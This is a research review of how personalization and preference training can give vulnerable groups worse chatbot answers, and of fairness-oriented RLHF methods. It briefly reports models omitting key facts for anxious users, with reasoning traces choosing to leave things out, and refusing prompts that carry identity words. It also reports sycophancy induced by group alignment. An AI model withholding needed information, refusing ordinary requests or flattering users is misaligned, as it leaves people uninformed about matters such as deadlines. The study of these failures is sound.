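*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on current models. It put 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and law to five inexpensive assistants, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each question, there were two or three points that the user needed to know. Cahyono varied what the assistant remembered about the user and counted the answers that left out at least one of those points. The test isn't a strict replication because it measures omissions rather than errors.

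Remembering that a user had left school at 15 or had a low income made no clear difference to any model. The largest effect was in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the oldest of the five, which omitted something important 8 percentage points more often (interval 1 to 15) for people who spoke English as a second language. Cahyono had predicted an effect of at least 10 points for Gemini and DeepSeek, but found none that large. With only 100 answers per model and persona, the test could have missed small differences.

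Users' stated feelings and preferences mattered more. When the memory included that a user got anxious and was "not good with numbers", three of the five models omitted important information 7 to 12 percentage points more often than when it held three irrelevant facts. A stored preference for short, simple answers had a larger effect. The share of incomplete answers rose from 4–16% to 12–64%, depending on the model, mostly because the answers were shorter.

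The office's chatbot might therefore stop mentioning deadlines to an anxious claimant who once told it that forms confuse her. When DeepSeek had the anxious user in memory, 78% of its reasoning traces contained a decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1% otherwise. In one case it didn't mention that flood insurance usually starts only after 30 days. It isn't clear that such omissions lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans about as often in nearly every condition, but a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a worried applicant may not be able to do. Language models also wrote, checked and graded the scenarios, and no subject experts reviewed them.

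Other recent tests found larger differences between users. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), several strong models did better on tests of emotional understanding when they remembered a wealthy, well-connected user than when they remembered one facing economic or social barriers. The differences varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse guidance than men, while a small Qwen model gave them better guidance. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real writing requests at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. A claimant with limited English would therefore get worse responses even if she told the chatbot nothing about herself.

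### Why some users get worse answers

Preference training could cause such gaps even without a majority outvoting a minority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model learns to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. If they are right, the model follows the preferences of raters who resemble these users but fails to meet the users' needs. Adding more such raters could widen the gaps.

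Safety training is a more likely cause of the refusals, since the same model answered the same question for other people. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) supports this explanation only in part. Haq and Saldías asked two open-weight models to respond to the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and began some prompts with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Changing "White" to "Black" raised the refusal rate of Gemma 3 12B by 7.5 points, while Qwen 3 VL 8B never refused anyone. Haq and Saldías attribute the refusals to safety filters that react to identity words. But only 38 of the 1,743 Gemma responses counted as refusals cited a policy or declined outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which could just as well result from confusion about an unfinished sentence.

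They also conclude that users avoid refusals by writing in dialect, but judging by their counts, leaving out the biography seems to have made most of the difference. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies after the Black biography and 848 after the White and Singaporean ones combined. Without a biography, it gave 95 when the instruction was in standard English and 116 when it was in African American English. Only Singaporean English, with 16, drew fewer evasive replies than standard English.

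Scarce training data is a plausible cause when the difficulty is with the language itself. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. They also cite a finding that reward models tend to give lower scores to text written in it. Of all these results, that finding comes closest to showing the effect of pooled training, because a reward model learns from people's comparisons. But the cause could be too few raters who use the dialect, instructions that favour standard English, or a starting model trained on little else.

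Zhou and colleagues found a simpler mechanism, in which the models' responses mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of a user's request but not its spelling mistakes. A model trained to continue text in a matching style might do this even if every rater were a non-native speaker.

Researchers could separate these causes by training one starting model several times, each time with a different mix of raters but the same text, instructions and safety training, and then testing each version with the same users. The experiments with simulated groups described earlier came close to this, but the studies of commercial models could test only the finished product. The town office can check whether its chatbot has the problem without knowing the cause. It could send the same question about a refused claim in fluent and broken English, with and without a remark about being anxious, and count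 how often the reply includes the appeal deadline.

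## Can the training objective protect the worst-off group?

Suppose the town office has one reward model for claimants and another for non-claimants. To train a single chatbot, it needs a rule for combining their scores. Ordinary RLHF in effect averages people's choices, so the larger group counts for more. Researchers have trained models using other rules, which give more weight to whichever group is doing worse.

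### Three rules and three replies

In the earlier example of a refused applicant, reply A suggests applying again, B explains in detail how to appeal, and C gives the appeal deadline in two sentences. Suppose the office could measure each reply's value to a member of each group on a scale from 0 to 1, and that claimants now slightly prefer B to C.

| Reply | Non-claimants (80) | Claimants (20) | Average | Worst-off group | Nash product |
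|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.84** | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.5** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.45 | **0.78** |

The average picks A. The max-min rule chooses the option under which the worst-off group does best, so it picks B. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the groups' utilities after raising each to the power of the group's population share. For C that gives 0.9^0.8 × 0.45^0.2, or 0.78, the highest of the three. (It is a different idea from Nash learning from human feedback.)

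Compared with C, reply A gives each non-claimant 0.1 more and each claimant 0.25 less. Non-claimants gain 8 units in total and claimants lose 5, so the town gains 3 overall. Reply B gives each claimant 0.05 more than C but each non-claimant 0.4 less, so claimants gain 1 unit in total and non-claimants lose 32. If the office kept the average but counted each claimant slightly more than 1.6 times as much as each non-claimant, it would pick C. To pick B, it would have to count each claimant more than 32 times as much.

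The rules also respond differently to the size of the group. Max-min would pick B even if the town had only one claimant. The Nash product would switch from C to A if claimants made up less than about 11.5% of the town, so it gives a small group only limited protection.

Because max-min ignores group size, a tiny group with extreme preferences can decide the outcome. Suppose one resident values A, B and C at 0.05 each and a useless reply D at 0.12, while the other 99 value D at 0.15. Max-min picks D, and the 99 lose most of what they had so that one can gain 0.07.

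A designer can choose something in between. One family of rules scores a reply by

(0.8 × *u*^*p* + 0.2 × *v*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *u* and *v* are its values to non-claimants and claimants. Setting *p* to 1 gives the average, letting *p* approach 0 gives the Nash product, and ever more negative values approach max-min. In the example, C wins for every *p* from about 0.58 down to about −15, so the office wouldn't need to settle the exact value. *Projection Optimization* (2025) studies rules with an adjustable *p* and proves that its method comes close to the max-min result at the extreme, if the designer sets a target near the best achievable minimum.

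### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues, who argued that a single reward must fail a distinctive group, proposed MaxMin-RLHF as a remedy. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Its first algorithm sorts the annotators by expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing group membership and improving the description of each group:

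1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, the program multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's choices. It assigns the person to the reward model with the highest product.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the assignments settle.

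The second algorithm trains the chatbot:

1. The program estimates the average reward that each group gets from the chatbot's current replies, using that group's own reward model.
2. It finds the group with the lowest average.
3. It takes one step of reinforcement learning to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.
4. It measures again. If another group is now at the bottom, the next step serves that group.

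Sorting people correctly takes several comparisons from each person. Suppose the two groups want opposite things, and each person's choices match their own group's preference 70% of the time. With one comparison per person, the program would put 14 of the town's 20 claimants in the claimant cluster, along with 24 of the 80 non-claimants. The cluster meant to represent claimants would have a non-claimant majority, even if both reward models were already correct. With 15 comparisons per person, the cluster would contain about 19 claimants and 4 non-claimants.

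Training also takes a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025) points out that the method requires reinforcement learning and several reward models, and that competing objectives make training unstable. The paper proposes combining preferences in a processing step after training instead, which takes less computation.

### What MaxMin-RLHF achieved

The main results come from the Tulu 2 tests described earlier, in which GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the outputs. The first pair of groups, P1, disagreed over whether answers should be simple or expert, the second over whether they should be concise or detailed, and the third over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. After four rounds, the program had sorted every simulated user into the right cluster.

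The table shows the percentage of the time each trained model beat the original Tulu 2 by the standards of the first and second group in each pair. In the last column, the first group is the majority.

| Pair | Max-min | Single reward, 1 to 1 | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2: concise / detailed | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
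| P3: friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min beat the single reward model trained at a 10-to-1 ratio by about 15 points for the P1 minority and did slightly better for the majority too. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training max-min's cluster reward models on 60 simulated users divided evenly between the groups, so the single reward model trained at 1 to 1 is a fairer comparison. Against that model, max-min gained 8 points for one P1 group and between 0.8 and 3 points for each of the other five groups. With only 50 test prompts, gains of 3 points or less could easily be chance.

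Max-min training must have improved something that both groups valued, perhaps the general quality of the answers, even though the groups wanted opposite things. If GPT-4 had applied the two groups' standards as exact opposites, each pair of win rates would have added up to 100, because every win for one group would have been a loss for the other. The 10-to-1 results add up to almost exactly 100 for P1 and P2, and to 101 for P3, so the 10-to-1 training mostly moved satisfaction from one group to the other. The max-min results add up to between 110 and 118.

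In the smaller test with film reviews, max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is encouraging, but a review can easily be both, so the test was more like finding reply C than choosing between A and B.

When a group supplies little data, its own reward model is likely to be poor, and max-min training then optimizes for a bad estimate of what the group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by using traits that groups share to improve the estimate for each. For claimants, the reward model could learn what a clear sentence looks like from everyone's choices, and use the claimants' few comparisons to learn the preferences particular to them. The paper gives a proof that its method outperforms MaxMin-RLHF, and reports that it beat existing methods in almost all of its experiments.

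### Shifting weight to the group that fits worst

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated and better-known training method.) They label each comparison with the annotator's group and add the label to the prompt. They then minimise

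the largest, over all groups, of the average loss on that group's comparisons

where a high loss means that the model predicts the group's choices badly. Each group has a weight. After drawing a comparison from a group, the program multiplies the group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, corrects for the group's size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the language model, taking a bigger step for comparisons from groups with more weight. Groups that the model has predicted badly so far therefore have more influence on what it learns next.

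An alternative is to weight each group's data in inverse proportion to its size. Ramesh and colleagues compared this with their adaptive weights in simulations with two groups. The adaptive weights gave a lower worst-group loss when the groups differed in both size and preferences. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect, while the adaptive weights still helped.

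They also trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The adaptive weights improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-fitting countries and narrowed the gap between countries. The second and fifth groups did worst. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, while China had the least and wasn't among the worst. The method helped the groups that were hardest to predict, which weren't necessarily the ones with the least data.

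The groups with the highest loss are not necessarily the ones with the most at stake. If a group's members split evenly on a question, no model can get its average loss below 0.69, whereas an 80/20 split allows a loss as low as 0.50. Training can therefore keep giving extra weight to a group that disagrees internally, without helping it, while a united group with far more at stake gets less. The survey experiment also treated each country's most popular answer as the correct one, so minorities within a country had no influence on the target. A method that protects countries from being outweighed by one another may therefore do nothing for a vulnerable group within a country, such as benefit claimants in Japan.

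Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective might be too conservative and reduce average performance. They offer a version with a parameter that balances the worst group's performance against the average, but leave open how to set it. When groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, they see no significant advantage over ordinary training.

### Finding the weights first

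Both methods adjust the language model repeatedly, and the worst-off group may keep changing as they do. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid most of these repeated adjustments for a broader class of problems, which they say includes MaxMin-RLHF.

The worst-off group's reward is the lowest value that any weighted average of the groups' rewards can take, because the lowest average puts all the weight on that group. Max-min training is therefore a contest in which one side picks the policy and the other picks the weights. Under mild conditions, the result is the same whichever side moves first. If the weights come first, the best policy for any given weights has a known formula, and so does the score it achieves:

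*D*(*w*) = β × average over prompts of ln(average over the starting model's replies of e^(*r*_*w*/β))

Here *r*_*w* is the reward for a reply when the groups have weights *w*, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Engineers can collect a batch of replies from the starting model, score them once, and search for the weights that minimize *D*(*w*). There is only one weight per group, and any local minimum of the function is also a global minimum. They then train the language model once, by ordinary means, on the reward with those weights.

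In the example with three replies and no KL penalty, the least favourable weighting gives claimants at least eight-ninths of the total weight, equivalent to counting each claimant at least 32 times. The office could therefore use the search to see how far max-min departs from equal weights before paying for any training.

Huang and colleagues tested their approach on making a model safer while keeping it helpful, not on groups of people. Using 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, they predicted well how much safer the trained models would be. The approach should carry over to groups if the groups' reward models are accurate and the sample contains good replies. If the starting model almost never mentions an appeal, the engineers would learn little from its replies about what claimants could gain.

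### Proportional shares and the Nash product

When groups want incompatible things, the rules can produce different mixtures of responses. Suppose response A is worth 1 to non-claimants and 0 to claimants, and response B is the reverse. The chatbot can choose between them at random, and there is no KL penalty.

| Rule | Chance of reply A | Chance of reply B | Adults who get their preferred reply |
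|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Nash product | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50 |

The Nash product gives each group influence in proportion to its size, which leads to the same split as ordinary training at β = 1. That seems fair for film recommendations but poorly suited to information about legal deadlines. Under max-min, a claimant would hear about the appeal half the time, which is still bad. Here, giving the model a better reply to choose would help more than changing the rule. Both groups can use reply C in the earlier example, but no rule can choose it if the model never produces it.

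Halpern and colleagues give a simpler case for the Nash product. If one reply is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, the averages are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first. In training, the product works like a weighted average in which each group's weight is its population share divided by its current utility. Under reply A in the three-reply example, non-claimants have a weight of 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8 and claimants 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. The twenty claimants together would have slightly more influence on training than the eighty non-claimants, and this influence would shrink as the claimants became better off.

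*APPA* (2026) also adapts the way it combines groups' rewards as training proceeds. It is designed for federated training, in which participants keep their own data instead of pooling it. It reports the average alignment across groups and the lowest group score. However, each group's score is an average over all the test questions. A chatbot that scored 0.8 with claimants on each of 49 questions and 0 on the one about appeal deadlines would still have a group score of 0.78, so the office would need to check that question separately.

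### Whose 0.5 is worth more?

All these rules require a measure of how well off each group is that is comparable across groups, and comparisons between two replies don't provide one. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only the differences between replies' scores, so adding the same amount to every score for claimants would leave its predictions unchanged but could change which group looks worst off.

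In the three-reply example, adding 0.3 to every claimant score makes max-min pick C instead of B and the Nash product pick A instead of C, while the average still picks A. If the office doubles every claimant score, the average switches from A to C and max-min from B to C, while the Nash product stays with C. Neither change alters anyone's preference between two replies. The Nash product therefore needs only a meaningful zero, the average needs only a common unit of measurement, and max-min needs both.

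Huang and colleagues solve part of the problem by measuring improvement over the starting model, which cancels any constant added to the scores. Applied to groups, this method would put every group at zero before training. If the starting model already serves claimants badly, the calculation omits that disadvantage, and a max-min rule would tend to equalise the groups' gains without making up for it.

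The unit of utility is harder to set. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistently a group's members choose one over the other, so a group that always agrees about greetings can show a larger gap than a group divided over something much more serious. Halpern and colleagues report that more comparisons per person can separate types of people, but that alone doesn't show that a point of claimants' utility equals a point of everyone else's. The office would have to make that judgement, perhaps using outside evidence such as how much money people lose when they miss an appeal.

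### Groups that nobody recorded

A max-min rule protects only the worst-off group in the data. If the office hires annotators through a contractor and none has ever claimed benefits, expectation-maximisation will still find clusters, perhaps people who like short answers and people who like long ones. Training will then prioritise whichever cluster is less satisfied, and the results will seem fair by the method's own measure.

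Clustering can also fail to identify claimants as a group even when they are in the data. If a developer asks for two clusters, the algorithm returns the two that best explain people's choices, and if most of the comparisons concern tone or length, claimants will be split between them. Asking for more clusters may help, but each will have less data, and there is a greater chance that one will contain a handful of people with extreme tastes, whom max-min protects as much as any other group. Labelling the groups in advance, as Ramesh and colleagues do, avoids this problem only if somebody thought to ask about benefits.

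*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that developers should preserve differences between groups when they learn the reward, because fixes after deployment treat only the symptoms. Its experiments use controlled data and fixed assumptions about the clusters, so they don't show whether a developer would find a vulnerable group that nobody had specified. These methods are also some way from routine use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some of the work connecting them to the theory of collective choice is still in preprint.

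### When groups misreport

Protecting whoever is worst off gives people a reason to look worse off than they are. In the three-reply example, max-min picks B if everyone is honest. Suppose non-claimants report that B and C are worth only 0.1 to them. The lowest reported value is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for both B and C, so max-min picks A, the non-claimants' favourite. Claimants could respond by reporting that A is worth nothing to them, and both sides would have reason to keep lowering the values they report.

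The other rules can be manipulated in different ways. Under the average, claimants could report 0 for A and 1 for C, which would raise C's average to 0.92 and lower A's to 0.80. Under the Nash product, anyone who can report a zero has a veto, because multiplying by zero gives zero. Claimants could get B by reporting that A and C are worthless, and a group of one could do the same. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum score above zero, but the choice of minimum then affects the result.

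People in RLHF usually choose between replies instead of stating utilities, which makes this kind of manipulation harder but not impossible. MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from these choices, so a few organised annotators could choose consistently enough to form their own cluster. Their cluster could be small, because the training ignores a cluster's size once it has a reward model. If the developer allowed only two clusters, theirs might even replace the claimants' cluster.

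*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, a recently proposed method for training when labellers manipulate their comparisons. It is approximately strategyproof, meaning that people can gain little by misreporting. The method relies on a median of separate statistical estimates, which barely moves when a few people exaggerate. But it cannot distinguish exaggeration from an honest minority view. If the office took the median of all 100 adults' estimates on a priority that divides the town 80 to 20, the result would be the non-claimants' view, and the claimants would have less influence than under the average.

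## Can a model keep different groups' judgments apart?

The max-min rule and its alternatives still produce one chatbot that answers everyone the same way. The town office could instead keep claimants' judgments separate from everyone else's and consult them where they matter. Much of the work on pluralistic alignment tries to do this by representing people's disagreements instead of averaging them out as noise.

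### A range of views, one view or a proportion

Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one reply. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when asked. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

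If a refused applicant asks what to do, an Overton chatbot mentions both reapplying and appealing, while a chatbot steered to the claimants' view explains the appeal. A distributional chatbot explains the appeal to one applicant in five. This would be useful for predicting survey results, but it is a poor way to inform people about deadlines.

Steering a model towards one group's view offers a small group the most, because no other view dilutes its own, but someone has to tell the model whose view to take. A model that presents a range of views can include a group of any size, provided that whoever decides which views are reasonable includes that group's. Such models are also becoming easier to build. Earlier systems combined several models trained on different communities and used another to summarise their outputs, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*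 (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

In each form, standard measures can hide a small group's absence. If the town's residents hold five views about the program and the chatbot leaves out only the claimants' view, it still covers 80% of the views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures gets both groups wrong but still matches the overall 50%. In another example, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model is off by only 0.1 on a common measure, even though it never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

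Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that clearly stated both which form of pluralism they tested and whose preferences they used as the standard. Four of them tested whether a model covers the range of views in a whole population, but none tested whether it covers the range within a particular subgroup.

### Predicting each rater

The idea of keeping different groups' judgments apart is older than chatbots. Websites use software to screen comments for harassment, and developers usually train it on the majority's label for each comment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that relying on the majority's label makes the software look better than it is. When the evaluation also counted labels from people outside the majority, a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

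*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) modelled each rater separately, using a dataset in which 18 people had made 86,529 judgments about posts on the social network Gab. Gordon and colleagues went further and let the software's operator choose whose judgments count:

1. A model learns to predict how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment.
2. The operator sets the composition of a jury, for example six women and six men, with a certain number of Black jurors.
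3. The program repeatedly draws people from the dataset who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them for each jury.
4. It reports the median of the juries' averages and shows how the jurors differed.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Compared with the dataset's raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, who made up at most about 3% of the raters. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Their model, which predicts individual jurors' ratings, was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on pooled labels.

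A jury still depends on the person who chooses its members, and that person may not recognise whom a comment targets. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) therefore automates the choice. One model identifies the group a text might harm, and another predicts how raters from that group would score it.

In an invented example, someone writes to a gay colleague on a public forum, "Nobody minds what you do at home, just keep it away from the kids." Ten people rate the message from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and the forum hides anything that averages above 2. Eight straight raters see a clumsy request and each give it a 1. Two gay raters recognise the old insinuation that gay people are a danger to children and give it a 3 and a 4.

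| Whose ratings count | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All ten raters | 1.5 | Message stays |
| Jury with 3 of 12 seats for gay raters | 1.6 | Message stays |
| Jury with 6 of 12 seats for gay raters | 2.25 | Forum hides it |
| Gay raters only, as the targeted group | 3.5 | Forum hides it |

Gay raters need at least five of the twelve jury seats to change the outcome. Jury learning can calculate the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, so an operator can see how much the verdict depends on the jury's composition. Fleisig and colleagues' method provides the targeted group's rating separately, and a moderator can use it to overrule the majority or send the message for review.

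Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group are usually the best judges of whether a statement harms them, because they are the most affected and have relevant experience. They accept that raters also disagree for other reasons, such as politics, and that only some dissenters are better informed. Their model reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points and predicted the targeted group's combined rating 22% better than the baseline.

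The method works only for groups that the dataset identifies. Fleisig and colleagues had information about raters' race, gender, sexuality, religion, education, politics and parenthood, but not about disability or whether they received benefits. If a message mocked benefit claimants, the program might identify the right group but find no raters recorded as belonging to it.

Modelling raters separately can also fail. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested three models on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that people had labelled for hate speech. The model trained on the majority's label and the one trained on the proportion of raters who chose each label were both 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on undisputed ones. For the model with a separate output for each rater, the gap was 28 points. Accuracy is hard to interpret here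 because, on a disputed post, it depends on whose label counts as correct. The separate-rater model was less confident in its mistakes, averaging 0.50 confidence, compared with 0.71 for the majority-label model. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that fixes made after labels are collected come too late, and that developers need to change how they collect them.

### Training on different groups' ratings

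Researchers have also tested how different people's ratings change what a model writes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, AAAI 2026). About three people rated each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers used the ratings to train seven language models with DPO and compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows the average change in toxicity relative to the models before this training.

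| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging everyone's ratings into a single number did nearly as well, so the gain can't come mainly from keeping people's ratings separate. Majority voting probably did worse because it discards so much information. If three people rate a reply 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the 5 is ignored, while the average is 3. Requiring full agreement discards even more, since it leaves only about 15% of the replies to learn from.

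Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants'. This gap doesn't show that the models trained on Black participants' ratings served Black users badly, because the two groups applied different standards. Black participants had rated the same replies as more emotionally aware than White participants had. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but they don't show whether Black participants would have preferred the model trained on their own ratings.

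A developer can also give each group its own reward model. For *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues did this for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa, using comparisons from the PRISM dataset. They started with a "global" reward model trained on broad data. They removed comparisons in which it already agreed with the country's rater, and gave each remaining comparison the weight

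e^((r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))/β)

up to a maximum of 1, where *r* is the global model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls. (It is not the β of the KL penalty.) A choice that strongly contradicts the global model therefore counts for little. Oh and colleagues reason that such a choice is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion, and they want to keep the country's model from becoming skewed.

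The same rule could give the town's claimants the least influence where they differ most from everyone else. A reward model trained on everyone's choices scores the reply about appeals ln 4 below the one about applying again. At β = 1, a claimant's choice of the appeal reply would get a weight of 0.25, and a score gap of 3 would reduce it to 0.05.

On average, Oh and colleagues' best version predicted 63.4% of raters' choices, compared with 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data and 58.6% for the global model. With a larger starting model, the advantage over ordinary training was only 0.15 points. The best version predicted only 28.7% of the choices in which a country's raters had contradicted the global model. Removing comparisons without reducing any weights raised this figure to 63% but lowered overall accuracy to 47%. These are the choices for which a group needs its own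 model, although Oh and colleagues don't regard a high score on them as good in itself.

### Equal training, unequal results

Groups may benefit unequally even if developers train on the same amount of data for each. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues adapted four open models to 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They turned survey questions into conversations and trained each model to prefer replies that argued for the group's most common answer. Within each category, such as income, every group had the same number of training pairs. The researchers then checked how often the model favoured the group's most common answer to new questions.

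After DPO training, the models matched every group better, but some groups gained more than others. Democrats gained 6.1 percentage points more than Republicans, women gained 6.3 more than men, and people who had never married gained 3.6 more than married people. Low-income people, the group most like claimants, gained 2.4 points more than high-income people, but the interval (−2.3 to 6.1) includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once. They warn that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, because some groups' answers may start further from the model's or be less consistent.

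The training also changed behaviour unrelated to the survey questions. Zhao and colleagues tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. One test used Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users judged that they had. Models adapted to Democrats validated the writers more than before, and models adapted to Republicans validated them less. But the Democrat versions were also less accepting of the writers' account of events, and less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Averaging the results into a single sycophancy score would hide much of this, because between half and seven-tenths of the changes would cancel out.

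Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model that has absorbed a group's views about family duties will judge a family quarrel differently for that reason alone. For the town office, the risk is a chatbot that sounds more like claimants but is worse at correcting them. If a claimant is sure that she has 60 days to appeal and the limit is 30, she needs the chatbot to correct her. The office would have to test whether the chatbot corrects such mistakes, in addition to testing how well it matches claimants' opinions.

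Telling a model which group a user belongs to helped much less than training it. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the untrained models gave the answer of the user's group 29.1% of the time. A one-line description of the user raised this to 30.2%, and DPO training raised it to 40.6%. Although the description made the models little better at representing the group, it did change their behaviour on the sycophancy tests.

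### Whom to ask

Better methods can't make up for missing claimants in the data. The simplest remedies are quotas, which reserve a fixed number of places for a group, and oversampling, which gives a group a larger share of the sample than it has of the population. In a city where a fifth of adults are claimants, a random sample of 100 adults would include about 20 claimants. If each group were evenly split on a question, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points for claimants and 11 for non-claimants. With 50 people from each group, it would be about 14 points for both. The British study of Universal Credit did much the same.

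Oversampling a group tells researchers more about it without deciding how much its answers should count. Researchers can report claimants' answers separately, or weight them down to a fifth of the total for a citywide figure. In ordinary RLHF, however, collecting more comparisons from a group also gives it more influence over the model. A quota also doesn't determine which claimants are included, and an online panel will tend to recruit those who are easiest to reach.

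Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to choose which individual comparisons to ask people about. A language model predicts everyone's preferences cheaply, and the developer can afford to replace only some predictions with real answers. Ding and colleagues measure how well the data represents a person by subtracting the average squared error of that person's labels from 1, and call the result the person's utility. Their program then repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest gain, where

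gain ≈ expected error × person's weight × (person's current utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The weight lets the developer favour a chosen group. The number ρ sets how much extra priority goes to people whom the data represents badly. At ρ = 1 they get none, and the priority grows as ρ falls.

Suppose a claimant's utility is 0.8 and a non-claimant's is 0.9, claimants have twice the weight, and ρ is −5. For the same expected error, asking the claimant is worth about 3.1 times as much as asking the non-claimant. The weight contributes a factor of 2 and the lower utility a factor of 1.56. After the claimant answers, her utility rises and her next answer is worth slightly less. Ding and colleagues prove that picking comparisons one at a time in this way gives the best possible total under the program's own estimates.

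Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial personas with artificial preferences, and the favoured group was a random tenth of them. The method was good at finding informative comparisons. With real labels for 20% of comparisons and predictions for the rest, training achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from a full set of real labels. Doubling the favoured group's weight and setting ρ to −5 made that group's labels about 4 points more accurate but lowered the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points. However, favouring a group hardly changed how well the final model predicted its preferences. In the two collections where the researchers compared four priority settings, no measure for the personas in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points.

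The method may also miss the people whose answers would help most. Nobody can tell in advance where the predictions are wrong, so the method estimates their error using other language models. If the main model gives a claimant a 90% chance of preferring the reply about applying again, and the other models agree, the estimated squared error is 0.09. If the true chance is 10%, the expected error is actually 0.73. Language models can make the same mistakes about a group when they learn about it from what outsiders write, and the program would then use its budget to ask other people. Reserving a quota of the budget for randomly chosen claimants would reduce this risk.

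### Groups within groups

Claimants don't all want the same thing. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group and found scores from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues trained only on each group's most common answer, so a group split 51 to 49 looked the same as a unanimous one. They acknowledge that such a model doesn't reflect the range of views in a group. Jury learning handles this better because it predicts each person's judgment, and two juries of claimants can reach different verdicts.

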